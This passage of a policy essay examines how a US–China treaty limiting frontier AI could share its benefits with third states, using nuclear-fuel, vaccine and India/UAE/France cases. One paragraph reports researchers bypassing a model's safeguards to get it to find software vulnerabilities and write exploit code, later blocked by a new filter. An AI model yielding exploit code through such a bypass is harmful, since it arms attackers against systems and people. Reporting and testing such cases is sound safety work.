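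Dennis and colleagues describe several possible sources of money. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Companies might agree to this while such profits still seemed remote, but their shareholders could object when payment was due. Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, though in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, which would grow if AI made those companies much richer.

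A treaty that halted frontier development would undermine two of these sources. Companies that could not build better models would be unlikely to reach the windfall threshold, and their shares might fall just as the fund needed money. Fixed contributions from the United States and China would be more dependable, as long as their legislatures kept approving them. A levy on new AI chips would be easy to collect, because under MIRI's draft the technical body would have to track every sale anyway. But a 1 per cent levy would need $500 billion of sales a year to raise $5 billion, and the two powers might be limiting chip production at the same time.

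Suppose the fund had $5 billion a year, about thirty times the ozone fund's average budget. If it divided the money equally among the roughly 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China, each country would receive about 77 cents per person, or around $53 million for France. A single leading training run may cost $1 billion by 2027, according to a forecast that Dennis and colleagues cite, so $53 million a year would be poor compensation for giving up a national AI programme.

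The fund could instead pay countries for what they gave up. Most of the money would then go to France, South Korea and the Netherlands, and hardly any to Ethiopia. American and Chinese taxpayers might reasonably object to subsidising rich countries, and poorer members might ask whether the promise to share AI's benefits had been kept.

Two accounts would probably work better. One could help poorer members according to their population and income, and pay for internet access and treaty compliance. The other could compensate owners for losses that auditors can check, such as chips that inspectors make them switch off or orders that a chip factory has to cancel. This second account would need a cut-off date like the ozone fund's, but earlier. France and the two powers would still have to bargain over the value of the models France had given up.

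### Would a halt leave enough to share?

Under a milder treaty, companies would keep producing better models, so the United States and China would have something new to offer each year. The joint laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose might also keep producing benefits, at first scientific results and perhaps later more general systems.

MIRI's proposed halt would still allow the scientific results, because members could keep building narrow systems for medicine or materials science. They would forgo more general systems and most of the wealth those might bring. The halt would also remove much of the reason for sharing older models, as Justen suggests. A provider gives up little by sharing last year's model when it has a better one to sell, but after a halt no better one would be coming.

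On the other hand, companies would no longer need the chips they had used for frontier training. They could use many of them to run existing models, and the United States and China could reserve part of that capacity for treaty members. This would be a large benefit at first, but AI chips typically last only a few years. The draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient chips and better algorithms, so the cost of running a model would probably fall more slowly than it has so far.

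For a country that has barely begun to use AI, existing models could still bring years of improvement in schools, clinics and government offices. Countries that already use these models widely, including most of the capable developers and chip suppliers, would gain much less. To persuade them to join, Washington and Beijing might have to offer something that Dennis and colleagues' classification leaves out. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists options including military protection, missile defence and a say in decisions about advanced AI. But South Korea already has American protection, so Washington would have to offer it something more.

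## Could third states rely on access continuing?

South Korea or France would have to judge whether any offer from the United States and China would still stand ten years later. A promise of remote access to AI is hard to trust because the provider can end access in minutes, while a state that has closed its laboratories may need years to rebuild them.

The two powers would favor providing remote access because they could cut off a state that cheated, but they could just as easily cut off a state that had kept its word. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot show that it will still want to keep the deal after the other has done its part.

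How much a state must rely on continued access depends on whether it could leave the treaty if access were cut off. For the illustrative state used earlier, membership with access is worth 7 a year (10 for the access and 1 in money, minus costs of 4), while staying out is worth 5. If the two powers cut off its access and it could leave at once and resume its old AI programme, it would be back at 5, so joining would never leave it worse off, however unreliable they were. If it were stuck in the treaty, still bearing costs of 4 for 1 in money, it would be at −3. It should then refuse to join if it expected to spend more than a fifth of the time without access. Over ten years, a 4 per cent chance each year of a permanent cutoff is enough to reach that threshold.

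### India's reactors at Tarapur

India had trouble relying on continued access to nuclear fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur. India agreed to run them only on American fuel and to accept safeguards on them.

Halfway through the agreement's term, Congress changed the conditions. The 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act required safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, and after a grace period of about two years this applied to existing agreements too. India refused to open its other facilities and argued that one party could not rewrite an agreement by passing a law at home. In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two shipments of fuel for Tarapur. President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted to block him, but the Senate allowed the shipments by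 48 votes to 46.

No Indian government could plan its electricity supply around such close votes. In 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel instead of the United States. The reactors kept running, but France later adopted the same condition as the United States, and India turned to China and then Russia.

India nearly lost its supply because of something it had done outside the Tarapur agreement. It had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which gave Congress an understandable reason for the law, but the plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor, and the United States did not accuse India of diverting fuel from Tarapur. A third state in an AI treaty could likewise keep every promise about AI and still lose access in a dispute over trade or a war.

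Indian negotiators had Tarapur in mind when they worked out the nuclear deal with Washington that led to the 2008 waiver. They secured two protections in case the main American promise did not hold. The United States agreed to support a strategic reserve of fuel in India and, if supplies failed, to join India in asking friendly suppliers such as France and Russia to restore them.

### A fuel bank that nobody seems to have used

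The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan takes the decision about who gets fuel away from supplier governments. The agency owns the bank's uranium, about 90 tonnes, which arrived at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan in late 2019. Donors including the United States, the European Union and a foundation backed by the investor Warren Buffett pledged about $150 million. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency had to sign transit agreements with Russia and China.

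A member of the IAEA can apply to buy uranium from the agency's fuel bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot buy fuel on the market or from another government. It must have safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, and the agency's board must not be examining any problem with them. The agency's director general decides whether a country qualifies, so no supplier has a veto. The buyer pays the market price in advance and may not enrich the uranium further or reprocess it without the agency's consent. India could not have used such a bank for Tarapur, because it refused the safeguards the bank requires.

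There is no public record of any country drawing on the bank. The bank may have discouraged suppliers from interrupting deliveries, but a simpler explanation is that countries could already buy fuel on the market. Cleary, writing before the bank opened, observed that most countries had no difficulty doing so, and that assurances of supply therefore added little for them.

An AI reserve might be in greater demand than a uranium reserve, because far fewer suppliers offer the best models. It would also be harder to keep, because computing time can't be stored, whereas uranium can be stored for decades. The reserve would have to consist of spare chips, which age whether or not anyone uses them, or of model weights, which somebody could steal.

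### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 foreign governments found out how quickly they could lose access to an American AI model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

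According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 pm, took effect immediately and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same, and trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, although according to the same post, government researchers agreed that its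 safeguards were very strong.

The US government restored access in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic first restored access for a set of American organisations and kept negotiating over access for its foreign partners. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

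The European Commission called for any such measures not to discriminate against partners. Anthropic could not restore access on its own, so the Commission then had to raise the matter with the White House. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those cut off, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a 2027 French presidential candidate, said that a country that depends on others for its technology could be disconnected overnight (Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*).

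India had joined Anthropic's cyber-defence programme only weeks before the US curbs on Anthropic's models. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quoted a senior official who said that India would seek to restore access through diplomatic channels. The Indian government also began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar). Under a US–China treaty, India would be asked to limit efforts of this kind.

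The episode is weaker evidence about a treaty than some of these reactions suggest. Washington had made no treaty commitment to keep Fable 5 available, and the suspension lasted only 18 days. But on 12 June nobody in Paris or Delhi knew how long it would last, and the order treated allies and adversaries alike. The order also hurt American customers, which gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only foreigners would have lost access, and Washington would have been under less pressure at home to restore it.

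### What happened to shared vaccines

Governments have also interrupted supplies that a company had contracted to deliver. The World Health Organization and its partners set up COVAX in 2020 to give poorer countries a fair share of Covid-19 vaccines. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports, and the institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. COVAX delivered less than half of its target by the end of the year. India was only partly responsible, because rich countries had also bought up much of the early supply.

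Hardly any government would have exported those doses while its own citizens were dying. A promise to share computing time could fail for the same reason, for instance if a cyberattack left American hospitals and banks needing every available chip.

WHO members tried to do better in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines they produced, at least half of it donated. The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish that annex, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains.

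WHO member states missed their original deadline of May 2026 for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. After a ninth round of talks in November, they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). One dispute is over whether companies may obtain genetic sequences anonymously, as richer countries want. If they could, the WHO would struggle to know which companies owed vaccines in return, so poorer countries could hand over their data with no guarantee of getting anything back (Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*).

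A country cannot take back a genetic sequence after publishing it, much as France could not quickly reassemble a research team. Poorer countries have therefore insisted on settling the benefits first. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. In an earlier case, Indonesia largely stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO in 2007 because it did not expect to be able to afford the resulting vaccines. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a system for pandemic influenza under which manufacturers sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in return for samples. Indonesia could bargain because the WHO would keep needing new samples.

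### What could make the promise more reliable?

The two powers would still need to be able to cut off states that broke the treaty, or the benefits would give nobody a reason to comply. A useful remedy would preserve that ability but make it harder to cut states off for other purposes.

The easiest remedy is a precise legal duty. A treaty article could set how much computing time each member would receive, require several months' notice of any suspension, and let an independent panel decide whether a member had broken the rules. This would prevent a supplier from claiming that it had promised nothing definite, as it could under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also discourage sudden orders like the one in June. But the treaty would need an exception for emergencies, and Washington would probably have called Fable 5 an emergency. A treaty also would not bind Congress completely,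 because under American law a later statute overrides an earlier treaty.

Money held in escrow would compensate a state that was wrongly cut off. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests making each side deposit something valuable that it would lose by breaking the agreement. The United States and Iran set up a similar arrangement when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. Iran put $1 billion into an account at a Dutch bank to pay American claimants and promised to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid many claims, though a tribunal later found that Iran had not kept it topped up.

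For an AI treaty, the deposit would have to be outside the supplier's control and be paid out when the panel decided. A deposit of $310 million would buy 10,000 chips at the 2025 prices used earlier. But if the United States had also stopped chip exports, France would have the money but no chips to buy. Escrow therefore makes a breach more expensive for the supplier but does not restore the service.

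Installing the model on machines in the recipient's own country would prevent a sudden loss of service. The supplier could stop sending updates but could not turn the model off from abroad unless it had built in a way to do so. This remedy works best with the strictest treaty, because under a halt like MIRI's the local copy would stay close to the best available until the chips wore out. If the treaty allowed development to continue, the copy would soon fall behind. The drawback is that the recipient's government might copy the weights, as described earlier. The supplier could reduce this risk by encrypting the model and leaving a key with a neutral body, which would release the key only after an unjustified cutoff. France would then have to trust the neutral body, and the supplier would have to trust that nobody could break the encryption.

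Buying from several suppliers protects a state against a decision by any one of them, and India kept Tarapur running by changing suppliers. But this works only if the suppliers answer to different governments. During the Fable 5 suspension, OpenAI limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request, so a customer could not have escaped Washington's influence by switching from one American company to the other. A third state would do better with one American and one Chinese supplier, but even that would not help if the two governments acted together, and a treaty that made them partners would make joint action easier. The two governments would also have to agree not to supply customers the other had cut off for a real violation, or the threat of a cutoff would no longer deter violations.

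A multilateral operator, an international body with its own data centres and models, would prevent a supplier's government from stopping the service by ordering a company to cut it off. The nuclear record is discouraging. In the 1970s the United States wanted any plant in Iran for reprocessing used fuel to be multinational, and Iranian negotiators rejected the idea as a way to impose outside control. According to Cleary, Henry Kissinger supported such plants in public but called the concept a "fraud" in private. He worried that the host could expel its foreign partners, and that they might not protest for fear of harming their other interests.

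Iran fared no better as a partner in a foreign plant. It lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a multinational enrichment company, and acquired an indirect 10 per cent share in its plant in France. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government pulled out of the arrangement and later asked for its uranium, but France did not deliver any. An AI operator would have the same weakness if all its machines were in one country. It would be harder to stop if it had data centres in several countries, though it would still need new chips from companies that the two powers could restrict.

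Phased concessions address the other half of the problem, which is that the state can't reverse what it has given up. Justen suggests that each side take small, reversible steps before larger ones, so that a country could halt its AI programme without dismantling it and restart if the other side cheated. In the illustrative example, this raises the value of the state's fallback from −3 towards 5, so the state can tolerate a much higher risk of being cut off.

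Iran protected itself in this way under the 2015 nuclear deal. It put thousands of centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring and did not have to destroy most of them. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran still had the equipment and knowledge to expand enrichment again, so from its side the precaution proved justified. But the precaution also creates a risk for other countries, because a state that can restart quickly after a broken promise could also do so for a worse reason.

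MIRI's draft takes the opposite approach and would require a departing state to give up its large clusters. A compromise might let France keep a sealed data centre under inspection and a research team working on permitted systems. The United States and China would have to accept a shorter warning time if France left, and France would have to keep paying for researchers and buildings it could not fully use.

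Some European proposals would instead give the recipient a way to retaliate. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argued after the suspension that Europe should secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, similarly proposed that Europe host American data centres in return for firm agreements on access. An American company with billions of dollars of equipment in France would have a strong reason to lobby against a cutoff. Such deals would help the countries with the most to offer, but not Ethiopia. They would also depend on Washington letting American companies build data centres abroad.

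### What if a power became too strong to need its promises?

These remedies all rely on the supplier caring about the consequences of breaking its word. Justen argues that a country far enough ahead in AI might not. Very advanced systems could give it new weapons, enormous wealth or protection against nuclear attack, and it could then ignore almost any commitment with few consequences. He admits that these examples are speculative. But if other governments believed that the United States might reach such a position, that belief would be enough for them to refuse a deal today, even if it were wrong, and Justen leaves this problem unsolved.

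Much of this argument no longer applies if the treaty places a verified limit on both powers. If neither the US nor China can build systems that would make it immune to outside pressure, each will still need trading partners, chip suppliers and allies, and escrowed money or the threat of retaliation will still give it some reason to maintain access. A treaty that only required testing before release would be less reassuring, because the two powers could keep extending their lead over other countries.

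However, third states would need to be able to verify that the limit was holding. Under MIRI's draft, only the United States and China would be guaranteed the inspectors' findings. China would have strong reason to watch for American cheating and raise the alarm, but less reason to tell France about a violation it had decided to match or trade for a concession. Giving third states their own inspectors, or at least the full inspection reports, would therefore make both the limit and the promise of access more believable.

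Even a perfectly verified limit on training would leave the United States able to cut off foreign users with an ordinary export-control order, as it did in June 2026. India, a large country with nuclear weapons, first responded by planning a diplomatic approach. The limit would keep that imbalance from growing but would not remove it.

The limit might also end. If the treaty collapsed after ten years, the United States and China would still have their chip companies, their largest data centres and many of their researchers, while a third state that had closed its laboratories would be further behind than when it signed. Justen's problem would then return in full. Before signing, France would have good reason to demand protection against this, such as the right to keep its research team.

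## What do third states want, and what could they do instead of joining?

More than twenty governments have said how they want frontier AI controlled, although there is not yet a US–China limit on AI for them to accept or refuse. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint declaration. Its first signatories were 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

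The declaration asks companies to test their models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. It asks governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to each other, and ensure that countries in every region have scientific expertise and evaluators they can trust. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

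The signatures are weak evidence that these countries would accept a ceiling on training. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. It also does not ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. An institution that calls a meeting when a model becomes dangerous may have no power to stop anyone from building it.

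Nine more countries signed soon after, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October to discuss next steps (Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026)). Wong suggested a pilot scheme for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines do. Experts from interested countries were then to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

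Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* noted that India, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France were missing from the first list of signatories. The countries pressing hardest for global safeguards are mostly consumers of AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by calling for control, so its signature is weak evidence of what South Korea or France would do. The Dutch signature is more interesting because a chip cutoff would depend on the Netherlands.

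Countries that did not sign the declaration calling for global AI regulation did not necessarily oppose it. The British prime minister said he would rather develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, and the French foreign minister called for rules set within the UN, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

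France then produced its own text. On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting that brought together the leaders of eight countries (including Japan, Britain, Bahrain and Sierra Leone), the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven AI companies. The resulting Paris Call commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing results that are not sensitive, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Developers also promised to have a way of shutting their systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but that the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. As far as the published accounts show, no signatory promised to stop building more capable models.

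### Access, domestic capability and a vote

When governments talk about sharing AI, they ask for three things: access to working AI that their citizens can afford, domestic capability (their own engineers, data centres and models), and a vote on the rules. The September declaration touches on all three. It warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, and calls for scientific capacity in every region and for UN members to explore the new institution. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is vaguer, saying that advanced AI should be "widely available to all".

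Developing countries have put more weight on gaining AI capability than the European texts do. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for computing infrastructure, skills and local companies. Three months later, the BRICS group, which includes India, the UAE, South Africa and Ethiopia as well as China, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to develop the technology. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance also meant ensuring access for the Global South, which lacked computing power, talent, data and money. He added that India was building its own large language model.

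Rich countries want capability too. Finland and Estonia both signed the September declaration but have also asked the EU to invest in European frontier models as a foundation for its influence over AI, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. A country can consistently want both strict safety rules and a national or European model, but a treaty like MIRI's would provide the rules by ruling out the model.

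Access to someone else's model meets only the first demand. A Kenyan hospital might benefit greatly from using an American model to summarise patient records, but this would not create a Kenyan company able to build such a model, or give the Kenyan government a say in when the training ceiling should rise. More generous access would not do either, so a negotiator who responds to a refusal by doubling the free computing time might be offering something the country did not ask for.

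The demand for a vote is a particular problem for a treaty run by two countries. India has long objected to such arrangements, and its officials used to call the NPT "nuclear apartheid". When Trump called his October 2025 meeting with Xi the "G2", Indian commentators disliked the suggestion that two powers could settle the world's business between them. A council like the one in MIRI's draft, where only the United States and China vote, would formalize that idea in a treaty.

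The US government is not currently offering other countries a vote. According to Reporter.gr, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN in September that the speed of progress was no reason to halt AI development or constrain it with new global governance structures.

### Can conditional help become coercion?

A state whose hospitals, tax offices and schools rely on AI access cannot easily refuse new demands from the provider. The provider might begin with conditions about training limits and later add others about trade, military bases or UN votes. Critics of the technology industry already describe something like this without any treaty. The sociologist Michael Kwet, writing about South Africa in 2019, used the term "digital colonialism" for foreign companies owning a country's digital infrastructure and so shaping what the country can do with it.

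Recent American policy gives the worry some support. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The US government had just warned that using those chips anywhere might break American export rules. Malaysia never fully explained the reversal, so the warning may not have caused it. But Malaysia buys most of its advanced chips from American companies, so it had an obvious reason to heed the warning.

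Supporters of a bargain can reply that a country that stays out is also dependent. It would still need foreign chips and models, with no treaty right to either. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, though it had signed no treaty. A precise legal guarantee of access might leave a poor country less exposed to a supplier's changes of policy than it is now.

This reply seems right for countries with little AI industry, provided that the guarantees are real. It is weaker for France, which would give up partial independence for dependence with better protections. The kind of help also matters. A country that receives subsidised queries to a foreign model for ten years may be no better able to manage without it. If the same money had paid for local engineers, language data and evaluators, the country could bargain from a stronger position when the terms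 came up for renewal. Both powers might prefer to provide queries because that would leave the country with less bargaining power.

### What an outsider could still get

A state that refused the bargain could still get AI by downloading open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these trailed the best closed models by about four months. If that lag persisted, early access to the best models would give a country only about a four-month head start. That would matter very little for translating school textbooks, but it could matter a lot for defending a bank against attackers who may already have the better model.

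The estimate is an average over tests of general ability, so the gap may be wider for particular tasks. It also leaves out the hardware needed to run a model. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up about 671 gigabytes, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. A ministry would therefore need two such servers, or sixteen chips, which is the most that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. Even under a very strict treaty, a government could lawfully run a copy of R1 for its own officials without on-site inspection, though it would need many more chips to serve a whole country.

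Open-weight models are now only four months behind closed ones because their developers keep training better models. MIRI's draft would prevent this, since its training ceiling is below what R1 required. Closed models that existed at signing would keep their lead, so access to them would remain a valuable inducement. Open-weight models would catch up, as suggested earlier, only if the ceiling were close to the current frontier.

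An outsider could also buy AI services from abroad, including from another outsider, so one country's refusal to join makes the next refusal easier. If France stayed out and Mistral kept improving its models, India and Brazil would have a supplier that neither Washington nor Beijing controlled. The two powers would then have to offer India more to join than if France were a member.

Domestic chips are much further off. India's largest chip project, a plant that Tata is building in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner, is designed for 28-nanometre and older technology, several generations behind what is used to make the chips that train frontier models. The plant also relies on imported equipment. A government that counted on domestic AI chips as its alternative to joining would probably have to wait until well into the 2030s.

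The value of these alternatives depends heavily on whether the United States and China act together. The last column of the table assumes a strict treaty like MIRI's.

| Alternative to joining | If the two powers compete | If they coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | New ones every few months | Existing copies keep working, but lawful successors are limited |
| Foreign AI services | Available from American, Chinese and other companies | Existing models only, and members may refuse to serve outsiders |
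| Imported chips | Available from whichever supplier asks for less | Normally refused, so the existing stock wears out |
| Domestic chips | Slow and dependent on foreign equipment | Slower still, because members also withhold the equipment |

### Rival offers from Washington and Beijing

The two powers are currently competing. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications. Groups of companies propose packages, and the government supports the ones it selects with financing and diplomacy. Kratsios announced at India's AI summit in February 2026 that partner countries' own companies could be included, which partly meets the demand for capability. But Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. The two policies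 could coexist if foreign companies owned the buildings, though a buyer would want that clarified before relying on either.

The United States has also gathered friendly countries into Pax Silica, which it launched in 2025 to build secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical raw materials and to protect sensitive technologies. The Norwegian Government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* puts the membership at fourteen, including Norway, India, Qatar, Japan and Australia. Norwegian officials hoped that joining would improve their companies' access to markets, according to Digital Watch's *Norway joins Pax Silica initiative to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains*. The UAE had joined in January 2026. Norway, Finland and the UAE belong to this American-led group and have also signed a declaration that the United States has not signed.

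The Gulf has received the most valuable offers. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi planned for five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

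G42 had already begun to cut ties with Chinese companies to get this access. It had long worked with Huawei and others, but in late 2023 its chief executive said that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following April. This is the closest parallel in AI to the nuclear deals of the 1970s, in which a supplier used a good that only it could provide to change a customer's behaviour. Here, though, the behaviour was G42's dealings with China, and Washington did not ask the company to limit the size of its models.

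China's offers are broader and cheaper. In 2024 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. In an action plan that September, it promised ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. A few training courses will not transform a country's AI industry, and China has had too few advanced chips to export them on the scale the United States does. China's most useful contribution has probably been the open-weight models that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish for anyone to use.

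The United States mainly offers chips, which it can withhold, and China mainly offers models, which it has already released to everyone. Competition has weakened the conditions suppliers can attach to models much more than those they can attach to chips. An American company that required safety inspections in return for access to its model would lose customers to a free Chinese alternative, just as Egypt turned to Russia for its reactors. A country that wanted 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips had no other supplier. If Huawei's chips catch up with Nvidia's, the United States will lose some of this advantage.

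### What the two powers would have to coordinate

A joint treaty would require Washington and Beijing to stop undercutting each other. They would need to set the same conditions for chips, cloud computing and models, and rewrite existing agreements. G42, for example, promised to keep Chinese technology out, and a treaty co-sponsored by China could hardly require that of its members. The members of Pax Silica, whose purpose is largely to reduce reliance on China, would want to know whether their commitments still applied.

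If the two powers managed this, they might not need to offer much more. In the example, a state declined an offer worth 6 because its outside option was worth 8. Suppose that 3 of those 8 came from a rival supplier that didn't require restraint. Once that supplier imposed the same conditions, the outside option would fall to 5 and the state would accept the original offer. But the state would be worse off than before, and its government would know that the new conditions were the reason. Many smaller countries have benefited from the rivalry, so some might resist a US–China agreement simply because it ended the competition to offer them benefits.

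Weights already in circulation are harder to control, because a model stored on a disk gives off no signal an inspector could detect. The two governments could set a date after which developers needed permission to publish new weights, restrict further training of old models, as MIRI's draft does, and monitor the large clusters needed to run those models for millions of people. China would have to restrain some of its most successful companies, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The American government has also encouraged open models, partly to compete with the Chinese ones.

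Negotiating a ban on publishing model weights could at first lead to more releases. A developer that expected publication to become illegal in six months would have a reason to release its best weights before then. The US and China would therefore have to impose a temporary freeze on releases when talks began, before offering third states anything.

None of the four governments considered below has said how it would respond to such a treaty. The facts about their programmes are public, but the judgements about what they would accept are inferences.

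### India

By joining, India would give up an ambition to build frontier AI more than an existing programme. By late 2025 its government had arranged for researchers and companies to rent about 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices. If all the chips were as fast as H100s and ran as one cluster, they would reach MIRI's ceiling in about fifteen hours. They are of several types and spread among different companies, but the ceiling would still stop Indian developers well short of the models the United States and China have already built.

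More access to foreign models would probably not persuade India to join, because the Fable 5 suspension had already led it to plan for infrastructure under its own control. A voting seat on the council would address its main objection. A right to see the inspectors' reports from Chinese data centres might also do so, though no proposal offers one. India still disputes its border with China, so it would greatly value a verified limit on Chinese military AI. It would benefit from such a limit even without joining, but only members could be given the reports proving that the limit was holding.

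India might still refuse any arrangement with two permanent classes of member. It has also learned from the 2008 nuclear waiver that a large country can stay outside a treaty for decades and obtain the technology anyway. The most likely compromise is for India not to sign but to announce its own AI limits and perhaps invite some inspections, much as it has kept to a voluntary halt on nuclear testing without joining the test-ban treaty. The United States and China could accept that for as long as the limits held, though India would be free to drop them without giving twelve months' notice.

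### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE would give up both a model-building programme and part of a business plan. In 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights, trained on 3.5 trillion units of text called tokens. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, so the total was

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

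That is nearly four times MIRI's ceiling, and the model is now three years old. The institute trained it on computing power rented from Amazon, so the UAE passed the ceiling before it had large clusters of its own.

The obvious offer to the UAE would be a guaranteed supply of chips and the right to host data centres that run permitted models for other countries. The UAE has accepted similar bargains before, including G42's break with its Chinese suppliers and the 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. The nuclear agreement lets the UAE ask for new terms if the United States later gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal. A similar clause in an AI treaty would reassure a government that accepted early and worried that Saudi Arabia would hold out for more.

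The UAE signed the September declaration, which suggests at least some sympathy for oversight. It would be most likely to object to exit terms like those in MIRI's draft, because few investors would put tens of billions of dollars into a campus that would lose its chips if the country left the treaty. A halt to frontier training would also remove some of the campus's intended customers. Of the four countries, the UAE still looks the easiest to win over with chips, because it cannot run its business without them and has shown it will accept conditions to get them.

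### France

France has the most to lose of the four. In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3, trained from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so a cluster of that size would reach MIRI's ceiling in about eight days. EU law already treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as potentially posing a systemic risk and regulates their developers, but it allows them to be built. MIRI's draft would ban models a tenth of that size.

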